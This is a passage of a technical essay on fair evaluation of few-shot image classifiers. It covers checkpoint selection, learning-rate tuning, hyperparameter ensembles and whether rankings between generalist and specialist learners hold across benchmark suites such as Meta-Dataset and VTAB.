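Users don't know the best checkpoint for aircraft either, so they would also lose these 7 points. A realistic comparison should therefore include the loss. But it doesn't show that the generalist's design prevents it from learning the differences between aircraft. A better stopping rule might recover some of the points.

### What Fifty and colleagues report

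Hu and colleagues used the benchmark's validation classes to decide when to stop meta-training. Fifty and colleagues used the same code and settings to train their specialists, so they presumably decided when to stop in the same way.

Fifty and colleagues report early stopping with a window of 10 epochs for CAML and the other generalists. Training presumably ends when validation performance has not improved for ten epochs, but they don't say which data they use for validation. The training command in the notes to their code allows 100 epochs and appears to request a validation check after each one, but it doesn't name the validation data either.

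If the data used to choose CAML's checkpoint were held-out tasks from its four training sources, the procedure respects the universal setting. If they were the benchmarks' own validation classes, CAML had in-domain help. The paper states that CAML avoids meta-training on the benchmarks' training and validation splits, which makes the training sources more likely, but those splits could still have been used to decide when to stop training. Anyone relying on the comparison should check the training script.

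Fifty and colleagues also used one learning rate for every generalist and tuned nothing. They call the rate fixed at 0.00001, but their appendix describes a schedule in which it rises from zero to 0.00001 over 9,600 steps, then falls to 0.000001 along a cosine curve over another 360,000. A run that stops early therefore ends at a higher learning rate, for example 78% of the peak if it stops a third of the way through the decline. It also misses the small updates at the end of the schedule, which often improve accuracy.

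The CAML team say they avoided tuning, following the practice of Hu and colleagues, whose peak learning rate for meta-training was five times as high. However, using one rate for every learner does not guarantee equal treatment. CAML trains a large transformer on frozen features, while some of its rivals adjust the CLIP backbone itself, and a rate that suits one may be wrong for the other. The team kept fixed label vectors for their main results even though learned vectors did better on Aircraft, which suggests they didn't simply choose whatever scored best on the benchmarks.

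### Scores that fall when examples are added

The scores of some other generalists, including MetaOpt and SNAIL, suggest a problem in training or reporting. MetaOpt fits a support vector machine to each support set and trains the backbone to make this work well. SNAIL is an older learner that processes the support set as an ordered sequence.

| Learner | Benchmark | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
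| MetaOpt, trainable backbone | CUB | 71.5% | 41.2% |
| MetaOpt, trainable backbone | Aircraft | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| SNAIL | Aircraft | 48.9% | 35.8% |
| MetaOpt, frozen backbone | CUB | 87.9% | 97.2% |
| MetaOpt, frozen backbone | Aircraft | 64.8% | 82.6% |

Five examples per class contain all the information in one example and more, so accuracy should rise, and with a frozen backbone it does. Even with a trainable backbone, MetaOpt gained 2.2 to 25.7 points from the extra examples on each of the other nine benchmarks.

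There are several possible causes:

- **A failed checkpoint.** The team may have used different checkpoints for one and five shots, one of them bad. But MetaOpt reached 89.6% on tiered-ImageNet at five shots, so the bad checkpoint would have had to fail on only some datasets.
- **Overfitting.** Fifty and colleagues observe that MetaOpt tends to overfit when it updates the backbone. This could explain low scores on birds and aircraft, but it is less clear why five examples would then be worse than one.
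- **Swapped columns.** With the two numbers exchanged, MetaOpt would gain 30.3 points on CUB and 14.9 on Aircraft, and SNAIL would gain 13.1 on Aircraft. These gains are plausible, but the mistake would have to affect three pairs of numbers in a table whose other entries mostly look normal.

The published scores aren't enough to determine which cause is right. Rerunning the two learners at both shot counts with the same checkpoint would rule out at least some of the possible causes.

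The comparison between CAML and the specialists doesn't depend on these numbers. But CAML went through the same training procedure, so these numbers are a reason to examine it more closely. GPICL's scores on Aircraft are also odd, but in the other direction, jumping from 19.8% accuracy at one shot to 61.8% at five. An evaluator should check for such falls and jumps before publishing a table, which takes only a minute.

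### Stopping by activations on unlabelled images

A generalist could stop at a better point if the evaluator knew when its accuracy on the target images was about to fall. Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, try to detect this without any labels from the target dataset. They monitor the network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers produce for each image:

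1. They take the support images of one target task, without labels (five images for a 5-way 1-shot task), and some images from the source dataset's validation classes.
2. At each checkpoint, they pass both groups through the network and record the activations at every layer.
3. They summarise each layer's activations in four numbers for each group.
4. They follow each number through training, up to the point where validation accuracy peaks.
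5. They find the layer and number for which the two groups' curves move most strongly in opposite directions, and stop where this divergence begins.

Let an image's activations at one layer be z₁, z₂ and so on, and let E denote the average over the images in a group. The four numbers are

$$m_1=\sum_i E[z_i],\quad m_2=\sum_i E[z_i]^2,\quad m_3=\sum_i E[z_i^2],\quad m_4=\sum_{i\neq j}E[z_iz_j]$$

For example, suppose a layer produces only two activations per image, (1, 2) for one image and (3, 0) for another. Averaged over the two images, the activations are 2 and 1, so m₁ is 3 and m₂ is 5. Their average squares are 5 and 2, so m₃ is 7. Their average product is 1, which counts twice, so m₄ is 2. The difference m₃ − m₂ is the total variance, which measures how far apart the layer places the images.

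To measure divergence over the period from t₁ to t₂, they calculate the correlation ρ between the source curve and the target curve and multiply its negative by the length of the period:

$$d=-\rho\,(t_2-t_1)$$

The period ends at the validation peak, t₂. The method tries each possible start and chooses the one with the largest d. In an invented example, validation accuracy peaks at checkpoint 10. The source number rises steadily throughout, while the target number rises until checkpoint 6 and then falls at the same rate.

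| Start of period | Correlation | Length | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.69 | 7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | −0.91 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 4 | 4.0 |

d is largest for a start at checkpoint 4, so training would stop two checkpoints before the target curve turns. The formula favors long periods, which can make training stop a little early.

Guiroy and colleagues compared their method with validation-based stopping across several meta-learning algorithms and many pairs of source and target datasets. They excluded the task used for stopping from the evaluation and reported what share of the selection loss their method recovered.

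| Experiments | Share of selection loss recovered |
|---|---|
| All | 47.8% |
| Validation stopping reached less than 95% of the best accuracy | 69.2% |
| Validation stopping reached at least 95% of it | 14.5% |

These figures are shares of the lost accuracy, not percentage points. If the best checkpoint scores 60% and validation stopping picks one that scores 54%, recovering 69.2% of the loss adds about 4.2 points. If validation stopping already gets 59%, recovering 14.5% adds only 0.1. If the overall figure is a simple average over experiments, about 61% of them must be in the group with large losses, where stopping on source data lowered accuracy by more than a twentieth of what was achievable.

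A follow-up paper, *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to any setting that can increase in steps, such as training time, learning rate or batch size. The user keeps increasing the setting while source performance improves and the source and target activations move together, and stops when the activations start moving in opposite directions. The method assumes that as the setting increases, target error falls to a single lowest point and then rises. It only has to find that point, which is easier than estimating accuracy at every step.

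The main experiments use large networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, and the method chooses a checkpoint for photographs of food (Food-101), plants (PlantNet-300K) or wildlife (iNaturalist). Guiroy and colleagues report that it significantly improves on established ways of choosing checkpoints, and that it chooses well with as few as five unlabelled target images. They also use it to choose pre-training data. When source and target images are similar, they expect it to choose about the same checkpoint as ordinary validation, with little loss of performance because the best checkpoints for source and target are then close together.

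Whether a universal test should allow such methods is debatable. They technically meet the definition by Fifty and colleagues, because they need no labels, no meta-training on the benchmark and no fine-tuning. But they choose a checkpoint for each target dataset, so an evaluator using 11 benchmarks might test 11 different sets of weights instead of one fixed model. A public service also couldn't choose a checkpoint this way when it finishes training, because it wouldn't yet have its users' images.

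The service could instead keep every checkpoint and use each new task's support images to choose among them. For CAML, 100 checkpoints of a transformer with 302 million weights would take about 120 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. The service would also have to run the support images through every checkpoint before answering. An evaluator can reasonably test this approach, but should report it as a separate setting between universal and cross-domain.

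### A learning rate can remove the gap

Fine-tuning adds its own settings. Hu and colleagues tried several learning rates on the two ViT-small models used earlier as stand-ins for a generalist (meta-trained on ImageNet) and a specialist (meta-trained on eight datasets). The table gives their average accuracy over all ten datasets of Meta-Dataset.

| Fine-tuning | Generalist | Specialist | Specialist's lead (points) |
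|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.38% | 78.43% | 10.05 |
| Learning rate 0.01 everywhere | 76.05% | 76.09% | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.001 everywhere | 74.47% | 74.64% | 0.17 |
| Learning rate tuned for each dataset | 77.53% | 83.13% | 5.60 |

An evaluator who fine-tuned with a fixed learning rate would conclude that in-domain training is worthless, but the specialist is clearly better with a tuned rate or no fine-tuning. The models and test datasets are the same in every row.

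The fixed rate hurts the specialist because it changes features that already suit the test images. At a rate of 0.01, fine-tuning lowered the specialist's average on the eight datasets it had trained on from 84.1% to 76.8%, but raised its average on the other two from 55.7% to 73.3%. (The averages for the eight are calculated from the published averages for all ten and for the other two.) The generalist had trained on only one of the ten datasets, so its features were less suited to the test images to begin with.

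Hu and colleagues tune the learning rate separately for each dataset. They draw five extra tasks from it, try several rates such as 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and zero, and use the best one for all of that dataset's test tasks. Five tasks give only a rough estimate of how two rates compare. If the difference between them varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average over five tasks has a standard error of 4.5 points. That is precise enough to detect a gain of 30 points, as on traffic signs, but not a gain of one point. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal rates makes little difference to the results, however.

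The search also needs labelled images. Five 5-way 5-shot tasks with 15 query images per class contain 500 of them, 20 times as many as one support set, though Hu and colleagues describe this as preparing a few labelled images for each domain. Meta-Dataset's tasks are often larger. Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the extra tasks use the test classes. If so, the evaluator should make sure that no image is used for both tuning and testing.

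### Few-shot learning with hidden examples

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) described this problem earlier for language models in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They pointed out that researchers claimed to teach a model a task from a few examples but used many more to choose the wording of the prompt and other settings. They called this "tuned" few-shot learning and argued that a fair comparison would be with an ordinary model trained on all the labelled data, including the validation examples. In "true" few-shot learning, researchers must also use the few given examples to choose the settings.

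They tested how much the extra examples had helped by having nine language models, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, recall facts such as a person's birthplace. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they used five labelled examples to choose among about 12 prompts, either by cross-validation or by a related method that predicts each example from the ones before it.

The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most of the models, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating an average one. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Choosing settings the same way for ADAPET, which updates a language model's weights, lowered performance by 2% to 10% across eight tasks.

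The 5 to 7 points may include some luck. If the same test examples were used both to pick the best prompt and to measure its accuracy, that accuracy is too high. The models are also long out of date, but five examples are still too few to rank a dozen options reliably.

Perez and colleagues were also suspicious of papers that claimed to use no validation data, because the proposed methods were so elaborate that their developers must have had some way of finding out what worked. The same doubt applies to any generalist whose developers report no tuning. They still had to choose its number of layers, training sources and label encoding, and if they compared earlier versions on the test benchmarks, the final version has an advantage that isn't reflected in a count of tuned settings.

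### The hyperparameter ensemble

Luo and colleagues looked for a way to fine-tune without target validation data. They first showed how much the best settings vary. On ten 1-shot EuroSAT tasks, the best learning rate for the backbone ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005 and the best training length from 15 to 40 epochs. Some of this variation must be noise, because which setting does best on a single task is partly luck. But the settings with the best average over many tasks also differed between datasets, with training length ranging from 10 epochs for action photographs to 50 for plant diseases.

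Cross-validation on the support set didn't solve the problem, even with more than one example per class. At five shots, for instance, five-fold cross-validation chooses settings for 4-shot learning.

Their solution, the hyperparameter ensemble, avoids choosing. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model with each of N settings and averages the copies' outputs. If g_i(x) is the list of class scores that copy i gives to image x, the final scores are

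$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i(x)$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. These are raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, so the average differs from a majority vote. Suppose that three copies score heron and stork at (2, 1), (1.5, 1) and (0, 6). Two of the three favour heron, but the averages are 1.2 for heron and 2.7 for stork, so the ensemble predicts stork. One badly trained copy with extreme scores can therefore outweigh several good ones.

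This did not happen on average in their tests, which used DINOv2-small on 50 one-shot tasks per dataset.

| Dataset | Worst of nine settings | Mean of nine | Best of nine | Ensemble over learning rates | Ensemble over rates and training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 70.7% |
| Aircraft | 60.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 63.3% |

On EuroSAT, the ensemble came within one percentage point of the best setting, even though three of the nine settings scored below 46%. The ensemble needs no extra labelled images of the target kind, which is a clear advantage over the search by Hu and colleagues.

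The ensemble still needs validation data from somewhere. Luo and colleagues find the best settings on a held-out dataset and build a grid around them, multiplying and dividing each learning rate by five. For training length, they add 10 epochs to the best value and also use one third and two thirds of the result, so a best value of 20 gives 10, 20 and 30. (They describe the full grid as 3 × 3 in one place and 3 × 3 × 3 in another, so a replication should check whether it has nine settings or 27.)

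A poorly chosen held-out dataset could centre the grid on the wrong learning rate. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the best backbone learning rate was 0.000001 for Aircraft and at least ten times higher for each of the other five datasets. A grid centred on the Aircraft rate would reach only 0.000005 and miss the best rate for all five. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when they spaced the grid by factors of 3, 5 or 10. This tests the grid's width, but an evaluator should also test different centres.

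They also argue that the ensemble penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings, because the bad copies pull the average down. The evidence is weak. The correlation between a method's sensitivity and its shortfall from the best single setting was 0.38, so sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the shortfall.

The result on Aircraft is a more serious problem for comparing generalists with specialists. The ensemble beat every individual setting there, scoring 1.5 points above the best and 2.0 above the mean. Different copies make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. CAML and a nearest-centroid classifier on frozen features have no fine-tuning settings to vary, so neither gets this gain. If a fine-tuned specialist used the ensemble and the generalist did not, the gain alone could use up a 2-point margin.

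The evaluator can correct for this by also reporting the mean accuracy of the individual settings, which excludes the bonus. Alternatively, the evaluator can build an ensemble of the same size for the generalist from separate training runs with different random seeds. This would require more training compute but would compare one ensemble with another.

### Rules that treat both models alike

Giving both models the same validation data would not be fair. The benchmark's validation classes would give the generalist in-domain information, and withholding them from the specialist would handicap it in a way that no real user would. Each model should use the data that its own users would have, under the same procedure:

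1. The specialist chooses its checkpoint and settings on validation classes from its benchmark. The generalist uses three or four whole datasets that are in neither its training sources nor the test suite. These resemble its future work more closely than held-out tasks from its own sources do.
2. Both models have the same maximum number of epochs, the same interval between checkpoints and the same stopping window. If the learning rate follows a schedule, the evaluator also runs it to the end and lets the validation data choose between the early and final checkpoints.
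3. Both models try the same number of learning rates. With five rates each, 11 specialists need 55 training runs and one generalist needs five, but every model gets the same chance to find a good rate.
4. If either model fine-tunes, both have the same number of extra labelled images for choosing settings, or both have none. The results state that number.
5. The evaluator fixes all these choices before running any test task, and describes any earlier versions of either model that someone had already tried on the test benchmarks.

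The number of validation tasks should also be the same, because choosing a checkpoint by a noisy validation score tends to favor one that scored well by luck. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is typically 1.4 points, which is larger than the real difference between many checkpoints, so several hundred tasks are better. Using the same tasks for every checkpoint reduces the noise further, as in a paired test.

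After the main comparison, the evaluator can measure each model's selection loss by testing all its saved checkpoints on the benchmark. The evaluator should use half of the test tasks to find the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its accuracy, since using the same tasks for both would overstate the loss. This diagnostic uses test labels, so it must not replace the main result. But if it shows that the generalist lost 7 points to its stopping rule and the specialist lost none, the generalist's developers should work on the stopping rule before redesigning the learner.

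## Checking whether the ranking holds on other collections of datasets

Which of two learners performs better may depend on the suite of datasets, even when both get equal training and tuning. An evaluator should therefore check how much a ranking changes across suites before generalising from it.

### A joint test of two suites

Until 2021, researchers in transfer learning and meta-learning rarely tested on the same data. Transfer learning researchers, who pre-train a large network and fine-tune it for each task, used VTAB, while meta-learning researchers used Meta-Dataset. *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) combined the two suites and tested methods from both fields on all the data.

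The two halves of this joint test differ in their tasks as well as their images.

| | Meta-Dataset half | VTAB half |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 8 | 18 |
| Tasks per dataset | Usually 600 | 1 |
| Classes in a task | A random selection, at most 50 | All classes in the dataset |
| Support set | At most 500 images | 1,000 images |
| Query set | Up to 10 images per class, the same number for each | The dataset's whole test set |

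Dumoulin and colleagues also had to remove overlaps. They used ImageNet only for training and kept the flower dataset only in the VTAB half and the texture dataset only in the other half. VTAB sorts its datasets into three groups. Six are "natural" (photographs of animals, scenes and house numbers, for example), and four are "specialized" (satellite and medical images). The other eight are "structured", meaning that their classes are quantities or positions, such as the number of objects in a scene or the camera angle.

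The table compares six learners trained only on ImageNet. BiT (Big Transfer) fine-tunes a whole network on each task. CrossTransformers, a meta-learned variant of the nearest-centroid classifier, matches parts of the query image with parts of the support images. ProtoMAML starts from a nearest-centroid classifier and improves it with a few update steps.

| Learner | Network | Image width (pixels) | Meta-Dataset half | VTAB half |
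|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, large | ResNet-101x3 | 224 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| CrossTransformers | ResNet-34 | 224 | 71.6% | 50.5% |
| BiT, small | ResNet-18 | 126 | 68.0% | 62.9% |
| Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning baseline | ResNet-18 | 126 | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| ProtoMAML | ResNet-18 | 126 | 57.1% | 46.3% |
| Nearest centroid, meta-trained | ResNet-18 | 126 | 53.8% | 42.0% |

Among the six learners, 13 of the 15 pairs rank in the same order on both halves, Meta-Dataset and VTAB. Both exceptions involve CrossTransformers, which beats the small BiT and the fine-tuning baseline on Meta-Dataset but loses to them on VTAB. It used a larger network and larger images than they did, so a weaker backbone is unlikely to explain the losses.

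Tuning may be part of the reason. For VTAB, Dumoulin and colleagues chose BiT's learning rate and training length using validation images from the tested datasets, while the other learners could be tuned only on Meta-Dataset's validation tasks. But the fine-tuning baseline, which was also tuned without images from the tested datasets, still beat CrossTransformers on VTAB by 5.6 points. Each community had also developed its methods on its own suite, and researchers tend to keep ideas that work on the data they test on.

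Details of fine-tuning can also change which learner does better on a single dataset. The small BiT and the baseline both fine-tune a ResNet-18 on images of the same size. BiT scored 81.7% on birds, compared with 61.2% for the baseline, but the baseline did better on traffic signs, with 85.3% to BiT's 69.5%.

### A learner that leads on one suite and trails on the other

*Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) reported a clearer reversal later the same year. Its training method, LITE, processes a task's whole support set but calculates the weight updates from a random sample of it, typically 40 images. LITE scales up the result to compensate, so the updates are right on average. This saves enough memory to meta-train on large tasks and large images with one GPU.

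They used LITE to train Simple CNAPs, a learner with a frozen backbone. A small network takes the support set as input and outputs numbers that rescale and shift the backbone's features to suit the task. The learner then assigns each query to the nearest class centre, using a distance that accounts for the spread of each class. It needs no fine-tuning, so it would suit the universal setting if it had not been meta-trained on the training classes of six of the eight datasets in the Meta-Dataset half. Here it is compared with a BiT model that uses a ResNet-18 and 224-pixel images.

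| Group | Datasets | Simple CNAPs with LITE | BiT | Difference (points) | Datasets on which Simple CNAPs leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Dataset, all | 8 | 73.9% | 71.5% | +2.4 | 6 |
| Training classes seen | 6 | 79.2% | 72.7% | +6.5 | 6 |
| Dataset never seen | 2 | 57.9% | 67.7% | −9.8 | 0 |
| VTAB, all | 18 | 51.4% | 64.3% | −12.9 | 7 |
| Natural | 6 | 65.2% | 68.5% | −3.3 | 5 |
| Specialized | 4 | 71.9% | 80.8% | −8.9 | 2 |
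| Structured | 8 | 30.8% | 53.0% | −22.2 | 0 |

Simple CNAPs' lead of 2.4 points over BiT on Meta-Dataset is probably not due to the random choice of tasks. The published intervals for the eight datasets give an interval of about ±1.3 points for the average difference, even though BiT's are wide because it ran on only 60 tasks per dataset. But the whole lead comes from datasets on which Simple CNAPs had in-domain training. BiT is almost ten points ahead on traffic signs and MSCOCO, which neither learner had trained on, so the ranking changes within Meta-Dataset, even before considering VTAB.

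Task size may explain some of the losses on VTAB. Every VTAB task has 1,000 labelled images, however many classes there are. That is about 2.5 images per class for the 397 scenes of Sun397 and 100 per class for the ten land types of EuroSAT. Simple CNAPs leads on all six VTAB datasets with fewer than 30 images per class, and on only one of the 12 with more than 50. We would expect this if fine-tuning makes better use of extra images. However, the six datasets with many classes are also the ones whose classes are ordinary kinds of object, animal or scene, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A simple test would be to cut the support sets of the other 12 to ten images per class and run both learners again.

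The size of the training tasks matters less. Simple CNAPs averaged 51.4% on VTAB when Bronskill and colleagues meta-trained it with LITE, and 49.0% when they meta-trained it without LITE on tasks with at most 40 support images. The gap to BiT is more than five times as large as this 2.4-point difference.

Another part of the gap comes from how VTAB calculates accuracy. On a collection of retina photographs, BiT scored 74.5% and Simple CNAPs 40.3%. Nearly three quarters of the eyes there are healthy, so a program that always answered "healthy" would score about as well as BiT. A network fine-tuned on a random sample of the images learns how common each class is, while a rule based on class centres treats all classes as equally likely. Calculating accuracy separately for each class and then averaging the results would probably remove most of this difference, and Meta-Dataset does this automatically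 because its query sets are balanced.

Results differed on the structured tasks. In one, which requires locating a small white shape on a black background, BiT scored 98.6% and Simple CNAPs 12.3%. Training a backbone to recognise objects wherever they appear does little to make its features encode their position. Fine-tuning can restore that information, but rescaling the features of a frozen backbone apparently could not. This failure matters to someone offering a service for any visual task, though not to a user who only wants to sort animals.

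The backbones and image sizes also affect the result. Simple CNAPs used an EfficientNet-B0 with 4.0 million weights, while BiT used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million. With a ResNet-50, BiT scored 73.3% on Meta-Dataset and 65.4% on VTAB, nearly closing its gap with Simple CNAPs on Meta-Dataset. The large BiT in the earlier table leads Simple CNAPs on both halves, so the reversal holds only for smaller versions of BiT. The reversal also depends on Simple CNAPs using large images, because at 84 pixels it scored 68.4% on Meta-Dataset and trailed BiT there too. Testing both methods on one backbone would show how much of the reversal comes from the methods.

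### Training on many datasets or on ImageNet alone

A natural way to make a learner work well on new suites is to train it on more kinds of image. Early evidence suggested this helps mainly on datasets similar to the added ones. Triantafillou and colleagues trained seven methods on ImageNet's training classes, and then on the training classes of eight datasets together. Accuracy rose greatly on some datasets but fell on ImageNet with every method.

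Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Universal Representation Learning from Multiple Domains for Few-shot Classification*, suspected that the datasets interfere with one another during joint training. They first trained a separate ResNet-18 on each of the eight datasets. Then they trained a single network to classify all eight. On each dataset's images, this network also learned to imitate the predictions and features of that dataset's own network, a technique called distillation. Small linear maps translated between the networks' features.

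The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with training on ImageNet alone. The first column of changes shows the average across the seven methods tested in 2020. The figures for the distilled network come from a plain nearest-centroid classifier, without the extra adaptation step used in the paper's main results.

| Test dataset | In the training data? | Seven methods, joint training (2020) | Joint training (2021) | Distillation (2021) |
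|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Yes | +26.0 | +26.4 | +27.0 |
| Aircraft | Yes | +18.3 | +37.1 | +38.5 |
| Quick Draw | Yes | +14.4 | +27.6 | +27.9 |
| Birds | Yes | +2.3 | +7.4 | +9.1 |
| Flowers | Yes | +1.5 | +1.7 | +4.5 |
| Fungi | Yes | +1.0 | +20.3 | +24.6 |
| Textures | Yes | −0.7 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| ImageNet | Yes | −4.9 | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| Traffic signs | No | +0.3 | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| MSCOCO | No | −2.5 | −3.8 | +0.6 |
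| MNIST | No | Not tested | +16.3 | +13.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | Not tested | −0.6 | +3.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | Not tested | −3.0 | +2.5 |

For a generalist, the last five rows matter most, because they cover datasets that were not in training. The only large gain is on MNIST, whose handwritten digits resemble the handwritten characters of Omniglot. On the other four datasets, joint training lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average and distillation raised it by 2.2. Even with distillation, the gains on new kinds of image were far smaller than those on familiar ones.

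Both studies trained on the same collection, so the data alone can't easily explain why their results on fungi differ. Triantafillou and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on ImageNet's validation classes, which may have favoured models that learned less from the other datasets. Li and colleagues used the validation classes of all eight datasets.

When Dumoulin and colleagues added Meta-Dataset's other training sets to ImageNet, the nearest-centroid learner gained 6.5 points on the Meta-Dataset half of the joint test and lost 1.8 on the VTAB half. ProtoMAML gained 7.2 and lost 1.4. This moved ProtoMAML from 6.2 points behind the fine-tuning baseline to 0.9 ahead on Meta-Dataset, but its deficit on VTAB grew from 9.8 points to 10.6. An evaluator using only Meta-Dataset would have concluded that varied training data makes these learners more general.

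A few relevant classes in a very large training set can also decide a ranking. BiT with a ResNet-50, pre-trained on Google's JFT collection of 300 million images, averaged 74.1% on the Meta-Dataset half and led CrossTransformers by 2.5 points. Dumoulin and colleagues then removed every class related to aircraft, birds or fungi, about 3% of the images, and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell by 14.0 points on aircraft and 13.3 on birds, and its average dropped to 70.3%, 1.3 points behind CrossTransformers. That gap is within the uncertainty of 60 tasks per dataset, so neither model was clearly ahead. Removing only the duplicates of test images made no real difference.

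### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer learners show smaller reversals. Xu and colleagues compared their method, which leaves the backbone unchanged, with two that add modules inside it, TSA on convolutional networks and eTT on vision transformers. All the methods trained on each task's support set and were tested on the same 600 tasks per dataset. Xu and colleagues' published scores can be averaged separately over the nine datasets from Meta-Dataset and the eight they added.

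| Backbone | Rival | Lead on the nine Meta-Dataset datasets (points) | Lead on the eight additions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | TSA | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | TSA | +2.2 | −0.8 |
| ViT-small, trained with labels | eTT | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| ViT-small, DINO | eTT | −1.2 | −2.2 |

The new method does worse on the added datasets with all four backbones, and with the DINO ResNet-50 it goes from leading TSA to trailing it. Much of this comes from the two CIFAR datasets, which are related collections of tiny photographs. Without them, the method leads TSA by 0.1 points on the other six added datasets with that backbone.

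For the DINO transformer, Xu and colleagues also ran their method with smaller image patches, which eTT could not use because it ran out of memory. That version matches eTT on the nine datasets and is 0.6 points behind on the added ones. In 5-way 1-shot tasks on all 17 datasets, their method leads by 1.7 points with the ResNet-50 pre-trained on labelled data and trails by 1.3 with the DINO transformer, so the ranking also depends on the pre-training. Because the study has no in-domain model, it can show which way of adapting a general backbone works better, but not whether either can replace a model trained for one dataset.

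Multimodal language models are a new kind of competitor. Wang and colleagues propose DeCoDe, a method that pairs the query image with each support image and asks the model whether both show the same class. It uses the model's score for the answer "Yes" as a measure of similarity, then assigns the query to the class with the highest average score. A 5-way 5-shot task takes 25 questions per query.

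They report that DeCoDe beats earlier few-shot methods on both their six standard datasets and their six new ones. This is more persuasive than a win on either group alone, because CAML and a nearest-neighbour rule on SigLIP features ranked in opposite orders on the two groups. But some versions of DeCoDe also receive the class names or a description of the subject, such as "yoga pose", which image-only learners don't get, so a fair comparison with those learners should use the version that receives neither.

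Small differences between the methods are also uncertain. Each dataset has 1,000 tasks with one query image each, so at 80% accuracy the 95% interval for one dataset is about ±2.5 points. The closest model to an in-domain one is a version of Qwen3-VL that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 tasks from miniImageNet's training classes, and it is in-domain for only one of the 12 datasets.

### Regrouping the datasets

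An evaluator can test how easily a ranking would change with other datasets without running new experiments. The first check is to report the difference between two learners for each group of datasets, as in the table for Simple CNAPs and BiT. The groups should reflect properties that might matter to users, such as the kind of image, the number of examples per class and whether either learner had in-domain training. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the scores, as with the list of datasets.

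The second check is to drop one group of datasets at a time and recalculate the average. The averages below are for the score of Simple CNAPs with LITE minus the score of BiT, with every dataset counting equally.

| Datasets included | Number | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | −8.2 |
| Without Meta-Dataset | 18 | −12.9 |
| Without natural | 20 | −9.7 |
| Without specialized | 22 | −8.1 |
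| Without structured | 18 | −2.0 |

BiT stays ahead whichever group is left out, but its lead shrinks by three quarters without the structured tasks.

Weighting by source has a smaller effect. The eight structured tasks come from five collections of images, three of which supply two tasks each. If each collection counts once, the 26 datasets become 23 and BiT's lead falls from 8.2 to 5.8 points.

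The ranking also depends on how the scores are summarised. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend comparing methods by their average rank over the datasets, which prevents one extreme score from dominating. Simple CNAPs and BiT each win on 13 of the 26 datasets, so they tie on average rank, but BiT leads by eight points on average score. Readers need both results to see that BiT's wins are much larger than its losses.

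The selection most relevant to a claim about a universal classifier leaves out the structured tasks and the six datasets on which Simple CNAPs had in-domain training. On the remaining 12, BiT leads by 6.2 points on average, but Simple CNAPs wins on seven and the median difference is 0.8 points in its favour. Most of BiT's average lead comes from house numbers and retina photographs, where Simple CNAPs trails by more than 30 points each. This suggests that Simple CNAPs is about as accurate as this version of BiT on many new datasets but does much worse on a few.

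### Testing on a suite that someone else chose

Regrouping the datasets in a suite can't reveal a weakness that none of them would expose. Finding such a weakness requires a second suite, preferably one assembled by people with no stake in either learner. The evaluator should run both learners on it without changing or retuning them, and publish the result whatever it is.

Bronskill and colleagues' results illustrate why the origin of a suite matters. They also tested Simple CNAPs on ORBIT, a collection of videos that blind and partially sighted people filmed of their own belongings. On clean videos it identified the object in 91.8% of cases, compared with 85.9% for a baseline that fits only a new output layer to the same backbone. On cluttered videos the figures were 71.9% and 66.9%. Three of the six researchers had helped create ORBIT, while other people built VTAB, where their learner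 did worse than BiT. The learner was compared with a different rival on each suite, so these results only hint that it does better on a suite its own researchers helped create. Confirming this would require BiT's results on ORBIT.

A second suite is harder to find when the comparison includes specialists, because each dataset needs enough classes to split between training and testing. In VTAB, only six of the 18 datasets have more than 20 classes. Those six are also the only ones with fewer than 30 labelled images per class, and Simple CNAPs beat BiT on all of them. Requiring a specialist can therefore bias the choice of datasets towards those that suit one kind of learner. An evaluator can limit this bias by training specialists on every dataset with enough classes, and by comparing the generalist with a fine-tuned copy of its own backbone on the rest.
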